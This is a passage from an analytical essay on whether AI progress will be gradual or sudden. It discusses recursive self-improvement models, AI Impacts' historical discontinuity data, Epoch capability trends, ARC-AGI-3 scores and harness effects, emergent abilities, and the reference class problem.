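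Not all the reasons people give for calling LLMs different in kind bear on the pace of change. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* says that pre-trained models turned AI from an application into a technology that people can configure for specific uses. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander says that electricity made good and evil projects alike more efficient, but superintelligent AI would be "an entirely new class of actor" whose ethics people only partly control. That would be an enormous difference, but it concerns what might go wrong, and such an actor could still arrive slowly.

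Even if computing systems form a continuum from simple to general, that doesn't settle whether the old trends still hold. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives a sceptical argument for a difference in kind. It lists among the field's fallacies the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. It also quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this belief to treating the first monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell is arguing against optimism, since chess programs don't show that AGI is near. But an objector who accepts that narrow and general systems don't lie on one continuum can't also use the slow history of narrow programs as evidence that general ones will develop slowly.

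The falling cost of automating new tasks might be enough to break the trend. Suppose that a firm has 10 tasks that would each be worth €60,000 to automate, 100 worth €6,000 each and 10,000 worth €100 each. At a cost of €50,000 per task, it automates 10. At €5,000 it automates 110, and at €70 it automates all 10,110. The last fall in cost multiplies the number of automated tasks by about 92, but raises their total value only from €1.2 million to €2.2 million, because the firm had already automated the most valuable tasks. The change is therefore a break with the past when measured in tasks, but steady growth when measured in money. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how value is distributed across real tasks.

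A better reason to distrust the old trend is that one trained system improves at many tasks together. Suppose 100 tasks each have their own program, and each program has a 5% chance per year of becoming good enough to take over its task. About five tasks would be taken over each year, and a year with fifteen would come less than once in a thousand years, so the past record would be a useful guide to later years. Now suppose one system does all 100 tasks and has the same 5% chance per year of becoming good enough to take over all of them. Each task starts with the same odds as before, but all 100 would be taken over in the same year. There is a 60% chance that no task would be taken over in the first ten years, and a forecaster could learn almost nothing from those years about the size of the change that follows.

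Reality lies between these two extremes, because an LLM gets good enough at some tasks long before others. The GDPval scores suggest that it is some way from the calmer one. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, matched or beat the experts about 39% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so about 71% of the time four months later. An average over 44 occupations could hide large differences between them, and the test leaves out most of what makes a job hard. Even so, a single LLM release can improve at tasks as unrelated as nursing plans and legal briefs, which a payroll program never did. This seems enough to count as a difference in kind when forecasting capability, because the pace at which separate programs once improved at separate tasks is a poor guide to LLMs.

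The case is weaker for impact. When a model improves at 44 occupations at once, 44 kinds of employer still have to decide whether to trust it, each with its own rules, habits and liability. Those decisions may well be spread over decades, as they were with the electric motor, in which case the history of adoption would remain a decent guide. But while first adoption of LLMs may be as slow as ever, later improvements can reach existing users almost at once. A factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install it. A software company that has already built an LLM into its product can often switch to a better one by changing a setting, and all its customers have the new model the next morning.

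## Computers that help to build better computers

The second argument that AI differs in kind from other computing is that it can speed up its own development. A model that writes good code can help its developers build its successor, whereas a better payroll program never helped anyone write the next one. Szabo replies that computers have been helping to improve computers at least since the first compiler and the first circuit-design software. He is right about the history, but how much it proves depends on why those earlier feedback loops never led to runaway improvement.

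### What a compiler automates

A processor can carry out instructions only in its own numerical code, which the first programmers wrote themselves. A compiler produces that code from instructions that are easier to write. Given a line such as "pay = hours × rate", it works out where the two numbers are in memory, which instruction multiplies them and where to put the result. From the 1950s onwards, compilers saved programmers a great deal of tedious work. They also made new compilers easier to write, since a compiler is itself a program. But people still had to decide what each program should do without help from compilers.

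In a 2008 debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky used compilers to show how a loop of self-improvement can stop after one round. Some compilers make the programs they translate run faster, and a programmer can apply such a compiler to its own code. Suppose the compiler takes 15 minutes to translate itself and the new version is 50% faster, so it needs only 10. Translating it again produces the same program, which still needs 10 minutes, because the new version makes the same improvements more quickly but is no better at finding others.

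The loop in circuit design lasted much longer. Nobody can place billions of transistors by hand, so engineers use software to do it, and each generation of chips runs that software faster. Chips improved exponentially for decades, but at a fairly steady rate that took people more and more effort to sustain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in research across industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

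### Tools that improve tools

Hanson raised the general question in the same debate by asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool that was seeking venture capital. Its tools help to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson said that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

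Hanson's real-world example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped them much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

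Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had sped up the wrong part of the work. A computer made it easier to cut and paste text, but it didn't help anyone come up with good arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was handling the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20% would be only 2%. His team also got most of its technology from outside. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought the result would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work.

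LLMs partly meet his condition, since they now propose experiments and find errors in addition to typing. Hanson's point about small insights is still a reason to doubt that a single company will pull far ahead. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the whole industry can accelerate, because the industry is the large community he had in mind.

### The condition for acceleration

The usual name for this process, "recursive self-improvement", is about as vague as "AI". Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could include almost every technology in human history. Szabo's compiler fits that definition. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use the term only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, which today's LLMs have not done.

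Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if nobody added researchers or computing power. After allowing for ideas that have become harder to find and steps that remain slow, each round of improvement must make the next one easier for progress to accelerate, or at least no harder for it to continue at a steady rate.

The table shows three invented cases in which the first doubling of a system's efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling requires twice as much improvement as the one before, so the rate of discovery must also double each time for the next doubling to take 12 months.

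| When efficiency doubles, the rate of discovery rises | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.8 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If the last pattern never stopped, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machines improve.

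Slow steps can also limit the loop. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI then makes the same part ten times faster again, the project still takes 20.8 days, only about 35% faster than before. However fast that part becomes, the project can never be more than five times faster than it was at the start.

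Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into a textbook example. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude generates so much code that human review has become the slowest step. A later model may be able to review the code too, and then something else will become the slowest step. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the work until another part, or a natural limit, holds back progress. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

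Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = (share of the gain that survives × gain in research productivity) / (increase in difficulty)

Suppose a small improvement in a model could raise research productivity by 10%, 60% of this gain survives testing and review, and the same improvement makes further progress 8% harder. Then R is 0.6 × 10 / 8 = 0.75, and the effect fades from one generation of models to the next. If better review procedures let 90% of the gain survive, R rises to about 1.13 and the effect grows, even though the model is no more capable.

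In Burtsev's basic model, a larger budget speeds up progress without changing R. A laboratory can therefore progress very fast while R is below 1, and one that has just passed 1 may look ordinary for a while. So the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether a loop is feeding itself. Even after R passes 1, the acceleration may not last, because R falls again if further progress becomes hard enough.

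Laboratories can also pass the threshold together. If two similar laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's, their combined R is 1.1. Hanson's large community of tool builders could accelerate this way even without an UberTool.

### How much AI research AI does

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026.

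The share of AI development done by AI depends on what we count. Suppose a team adds 10,000 lines of code. People type 3,000, a code-completion tool that finishes half-typed lines supplies 2,000, and an LLM following instructions writes 5,000. AI's share is 50% if we count only the LLM's lines and 70% if we include code completion. If compilers count as AI, the share is 100%, because a compiler produced all the instructions that the processor runs. It would have been 100% decades ago too. If we instead count decisions about which projects to pursue, and people made them all, AI's share is zero.

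More code also doesn't speed up research proportionally. If coding had become eight times faster and nothing else had changed, research would be less than twice as fast unless coding had made up at least about 57% of the original work.

AI appears to be reaching other parts of the work too. Favaro and Clark, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, compared AI's decisions about research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. Deciding what to try next is closer to the thinking that Engelbart's tools left to people.

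Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the loop is now strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both been tripling each year, so tripling efficiency takes three times the effort. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To keep the loop going without outside help, those seven points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

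The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a 2026 survey of technical workers by the AI-testing organisation METR, would be about 4% per point.

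This is the best available estimate, but modest changes to its inputs can reverse the result. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure is about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means total research effort is growing fivefold a year, and efficiency still only triples, the threshold rises to about 23%.

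Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but appears to be getting stronger. The companies could help settle this by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how much each new model adds to research output. Outsiders have almost no data on how much the models add.

### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they pay little attention to recursive self-improvement. They don't think the field is close to achieving it. More importantly, they think many of the limits on building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A new model may need a new power station, for example, and a drug it designs still needs trials in patients. They also say that AI often speeds up steps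 that aren't the ones holding an organisation back. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise it.

Some of these limits affect AI development too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the messier tasks that make up most of the economy.

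Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. Some add that a sufficiently capable system wouldn't have to wait for existing firms, because it could earn money, hire people and set up new ones. This second argument depends on a system far more capable than today's, and it leaves open how AI would get past shortages of chips and electricity before reaching that level.

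A better reply is that AI companies are the first to use their own models. A laboratory doesn't need a hospital's trust or an insurer's approval before it lets a model write training software, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to hold back that part of the loop. Sales also pay for more chips and data, which help to build better models, and Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening within AI firms.

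The outside limits are therefore a stronger reason to expect slow economic effects than slow progress in capability. Even the economic effects could come faster if AI development accelerated enough, because a company deciding whether to wait would soon be comparing its old procedures with a much better system. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

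## What counts as a discontinuity

AI that helps with AI research could make progress a little faster each year, or it could produce a single model far ahead of everything before it. People call both of these "sudden". To tell them apart, forecasters need a measure of suddenness, and the research group AI Impacts has proposed one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extending the past trend. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

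size = (gain since the last record / past gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation.

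Some abrupt changes don't count as discontinuities. If a record doesn't change for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the discontinuity has size zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also excludes measures that start from zero. When a company sells its first scooter, the number of its scooters in use goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress but isn't interesting.

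The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve researchers fit to past data. The Great Eastern, a steamship from 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came roughly 400 years earlier than a steady percentage rate of growth would predict. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Royal Navy's biggest ships had been growing at an accelerating pace, roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. By that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

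### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts looked for jumps by collecting about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, personal contacts, a bounty on its website and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). It then examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
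| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, since one event can cause a jump in several trends. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

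On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% per decade. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound, because it picked trends that people already suspected of jumping. But it may have missed some jumps, since it followed several trends for only part of their history. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

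This base rate supports the objection if the forecast is about one particular measure, but supports it less if the forecast is about a jump in any of many measures. If 100 unrelated trends each have a 0.1% chance of a large jump per year, we should expect one about once a decade.

Discontinuities were also much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value, such as the cost-effectiveness of explosives, had none, but three is a small sample and value is hard to measure.

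AI Impacts found no jump of ten or more years' progress in either of its two AI trends. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. The other was image recognition. The neural network AlexNet made a famous advance there in 2012, but the record before it covers only two years. Both trends track systems that each did one job, so they are weak evidence about LLMs.

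### Capability can jump without impact

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic cut the time for a short message from over a week to less than a day. By AI Impacts' measure, that was more than 2,000 years of progress. But the cable transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in the cost of an explosion of a given size. They still changed warfare at once, so cost was the wrong measure of their impact.

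Penicillin, by contrast, was plainly an important drug, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity in US syphilis cases or deaths. The previous drug already worked about as well for patients who took it, though it was terrible to take, and deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin was widely used.

Steady improvement can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, so the jump came from the sixteen years of gradual progress that followed.

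People could have predicted some of these jumps. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes were, and a ballistic missile has to go very fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone who followed rockets in the 1950s could have worked out that the record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would leap once rockets had the range. Someone who followed only the record would have seen planes getting gradually faster.

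The adoption of AI likewise looks unusually fast when measured by the share of people who use it, but slight when measured by working hours. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after the first mass-market product. But most people used generative AI rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

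### A jump or a steeper slope

After a jump, a trend may return to its old rate or continue at a new one. In Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year after them. If this pattern is general, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is likely, though Grace says the pattern should be checked before anyone relies on it.

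A steeper slope without a jump is harder to notice, and AI seems to have had one recently. The best evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a composite of nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores together:

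expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 should score 12%, one with 160 should score 50%, and one with 170 should score 88%. Because every benchmark has its own curve, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

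*General capability*, a forum post, compares the units to IQ points, whose spacing comes from assumptions in the model. Going from 100 to 115 on such a scale may not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130, so a change of slope may partly reflect uneven spacing of the units.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The rate nearly doubled, but this would not register as a discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure. After one year at the new rate, the best score is 7 points above the old trend, which is less than one year of earlier progress. It would take more than eleven years to get ten years ahead of that trend. AI Impacts' measure is meant for abrupt advances, so it can miss a change in pace that matters a great deal over a decade.

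Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks more closely at whether the change was a jump or a bend. It fits eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checks how well each curve predicts the later data. Three of the measures, including the index and METR's estimate of how long a task models can complete, show strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit overall uses one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for the rest. The reasoning-model line starts higher and is two to three times as steep.

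The data suggest both a jump and a steeper slope, but several smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well. The three measures also lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and there is only a year of data from before reasoning models.

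The pace may have changed again since. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR added that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

### How breadth hides a jump

The objection relies on the gradual record of computing as a whole, but a broad category can look smooth even when everything in it changes abruptly. For example, 100 tasks might each start out 10% automated and jump to 90% within a single year, with two tasks jumping each year for fifty years. The change is sudden for the people who do a given task, but the average across all 100 tasks rises by only 2 × 80 / 100 = 1.6 percentage points a year, going from 10% to 90% over the fifty years.

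Now suppose one system takes over 30 of the tasks in a single year, while the other 70 stay spread out. In an ordinary year, 1.4 tasks change on average and the overall figure rises by about 1.1 points. In the year of the takeover, it rises by about 25 points. That is about 22 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 21 years.

In general, if k of the 100 tasks change together and the rest stay spread over fifty years, then

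size of the discontinuity = 50k / (100 − k) years

A moderate discontinuity requires 17 tasks to change together, and a large one requires 67. If only five change together, the jump is under three years, and hardly anyone looking at the average would notice it.

The timing needn't be exact either. If the new system takes over its 30 tasks at a rate of six a year for five years, the average rises by about 5.9 points a year, and no single year looks like a discontinuity. But a survey that measured automation only every five years would still show a jump of 21 years. Sparse data can make a steep slope look like a jump, and many of AI Impacts' historical series are sparse.

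AI Impacts makes a good objection to examples like these. A new program can spread to many machines at once, but it usually replaces a slightly worse program already on them. Similarly, a system that can do 30 tasks at 90% probably had a predecessor that did them at 70%, and another before that at 50%. Performance on the 30 tasks would still rise together, but over several releases. The size of the jump then depends on how much each release improves on the last, which developers and testers can measure.

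A smooth average is therefore reassuring only as long as the technologies it covers advance separately, as payroll programs and spam filters did. LLMs give us reason to doubt that capabilities still advance separately, though less reason to doubt this about impacts.

Grace is unsure whether broader trends are smoother. An average smooths out jumps in its parts, but most of the trends in AI Impacts' study are records, which depend only on the best example so far. A record that covers several technologies can jump when one overtakes another, even if each has been improving steadily. For example, the record altitude for any human-made object can jump when rockets overtake guns.

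### One test and forty tests in 2026

Results on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 clearly showed the effect of breadth. The benchmark gives a player small computer games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, untrained people could solve all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation revised its paper in April and put the best score at 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% under the same conditions for every developer, and described this as a "noticeable step-function change" in the leading models' abilities.

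GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly above the trend on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, and its September 2026 page on Astra gives that model 167. That is a gain of 13 points in nine and a half months. A pace of 15 points a year would have produced about 12, so by this measure Astra arrived roughly one month early.

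Both results can be right. In the formula behind the index, when ability rises steadily, a benchmark score rises slowly near the bottom of its range, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. On the invented benchmark above, a steady gain of 15 ability points a year would take the best score from 12% to 88% in sixteen months. One benchmark among nearly forty also can't move the index very far. But the index could miss a real jump if the best models were close to full marks on most of its benchmarks. On the invented benchmark, a rise in ability from 180 to 190 would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the score.

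The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 makes the rise in scores look steeper too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model's score on a level is based on the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the model takes, squared. A model that takes four times as many actions as the baseline gets 6.25%. If it halves its actions it gets 25%, and if it halves them again it gets 100%. The foundation reasonably wanted to discourage brute force, but the rule turns two equal improvements into gains of about 19 and 75 points.

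The rise also came in stages. In the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto lists 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that extending the line would put the benchmark near full marks by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July. At the average pace from March to July, going from there to Astra's 62.7% would have taken a little over four months, but it took six weeks. Astra was therefore about three months ahead of a four-month-old trend. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December the best score under the same conditions was 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2. This is very fast progress, but AI Impacts' measure needs years of earlier progress for comparison, and the test is too new to have them.

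Some of the progress may be specific to this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, says these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

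### The 99.9% score

Many people heard that Astra scored 99.9%, but that score came from a different harness. A harness is the software that passes a game's state to the model and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all developers and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses OpenAI's own method of condensing long sessions. Astra scored 96.7% on that harness even with its reasoning setting off, while its best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%.

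The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points between two OpenAI models, but on the same harness the gain was 55 points. The other 37 came from changing the test conditions. OpenAI had already demonstrated this effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the company's harness.

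The higher score is legitimate. Customers can use the features that the adapter turns on, so 99.9% may be a better guide to what they can get out of the model. But a trend has to be measured under the same conditions throughout, because switching harnesses halfway will produce a jump that doesn't come from the models.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar dispute several years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On several tasks, including arithmetic with few-digit numbers, models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Some people worried that the next, larger model might therefore have dangerous skills without warning.

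Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p¹⁰. The score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% when p goes from 50% to 70%, and then to 35% when p reaches 90%. The model's accuracy on each digit improves by 20 percentage points both times, but on a graph of the scores it seems to learn arithmetic only in the second step.

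Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp rise became smooth. They also showed that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They then deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

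This is strong evidence that sharp rises need not come from sharp changes inside a model. But the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. A bank can't use a transfer with nine correct digits out of ten, so for the bank the model goes from useless to useful within a narrow range of p. Partial credit still helps a forecaster because it shows improvement while the strict score is near zero, just as the range of aeroplanes could be tracked before any of them could cross the Atlantic.

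The graphs in this dispute also had model size or training compute on the horizontal axis, not the date. A skill that appears abruptly between one tested size and the next is a discontinuity in time only if developers move between those sizes quickly. If they take several years and release models of intermediate sizes, users will see the skill arrive gradually.

### Whether AGI would be a milestone

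In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that no threshold of capability would bring sudden economic effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked. If we define AGI by what a system can do, reaching it does not by itself change the economy, because companies still have to build products and reorganise around them. If we define it by its economic effects, we will recognise it only after they have happened. Either way, they argue, an announcement that somebody has built AGI would not help businesses and governments decide what to do next.

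*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that people may not be able to tell, even in hindsight, whether anyone has built AGI. ARC-AGI-3 illustrates this difficulty fairly well. ARC Prize designed its tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, yet it declined to call Astra AGI after a nearly perfect score because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. The guide also says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to the "normal technology" view, since the view predicts slow impact even if capability keeps advancing rapidly.

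There can still be thresholds even if no single point deserves the name AGI. For example, a model can pass the point at which a bank trusts it with transfers or a laboratory lets it run experiments alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such thresholds exist. They plan to turn their testing project into an early-warning system for the capability thresholds that AI agents must cross to transform particular fields. They regard crossing these thresholds as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

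The remaining disagreement is about whether many thresholds lie close together, which depends partly on how work divides into tasks. If a firm has 100 clerks who each spend equal time on ten tasks, every task that AI takes over frees a tenth of their original hours. If the workload stays the same, the firm then needs 90 clerks, then 80, and so on down to none. Each step removes ten jobs, including the last, when a system arrives that can do all ten tasks. AI Impacts argues against a jump near AGI on the general ground that people can usually combine a new technology with human work long before it replaces anyone.

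If 100 small hotels each employ one night porter with ten duties, each porter has to be in the building as long as there is even one duty a machine can't do. Automating nine of the duties would eliminate no jobs, but automating the tenth could eliminate all 100. For work like this, a system that can do the whole job matters far more than one that can do most of it, and Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weaker.

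They could answer that hotels would still take years to reorganize around the machine. Second Thoughts suggests two replies for people who expect fast change. The first is that employers had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies, but a sufficiently capable AI might adapt to the job as it is. The second is that if established firms hesitate, new ones might adopt AI at once and take their customers. Both replies depend on systems more reliable than today's, and neither applies where the law requires a person, as it does for signing a death certificate. In those cases the timing depends on a legislature, which can change the rule for everyone on the same day.

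## How the choice of category sets the base rate

The objection's third premise is that if a category has changed gradually, whatever belongs to it will probably keep changing gradually. People often reason this way, and it often works. Forecasters compare a new case with a group of past cases, called its reference class. The frequency of an event within that group is its base rate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team that was writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. The team expected to need about two years but took eight. After it made that estimate, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

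Kahneman's team had an obvious reference class, but most cases belong to several classes with different base rates. Suppose that 10% of twenty-year-old drivers have an accident in a given year, compared with 2% of drivers who have passed an advanced test. Both figures are correct, but neither tells an insurer the risk for a twenty-year-old who has passed the test. The insurer could look up other twenty-year-olds who have passed it, but there may be only thirty of them. If it also matches her car, her town and her job, she ends up as the only member of the class. Narrowing the class makes the data more relevant but can leave too little of it to give a reliable rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem.

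LLMs are computer programs, statistical methods, general-purpose technologies and part of a long attempt to build AGI. Whether they have a record of gradual change depends on which category a forecaster picks, so the third premise can't hold for every category at once. The premise failed badly for the atomic bomb, for example, even though earlier explosives had improved gradually for centuries.

### One rule and three starting dates

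A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes the effect of this choice easy to calculate. Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance is equally likely. The chance that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1) / (N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

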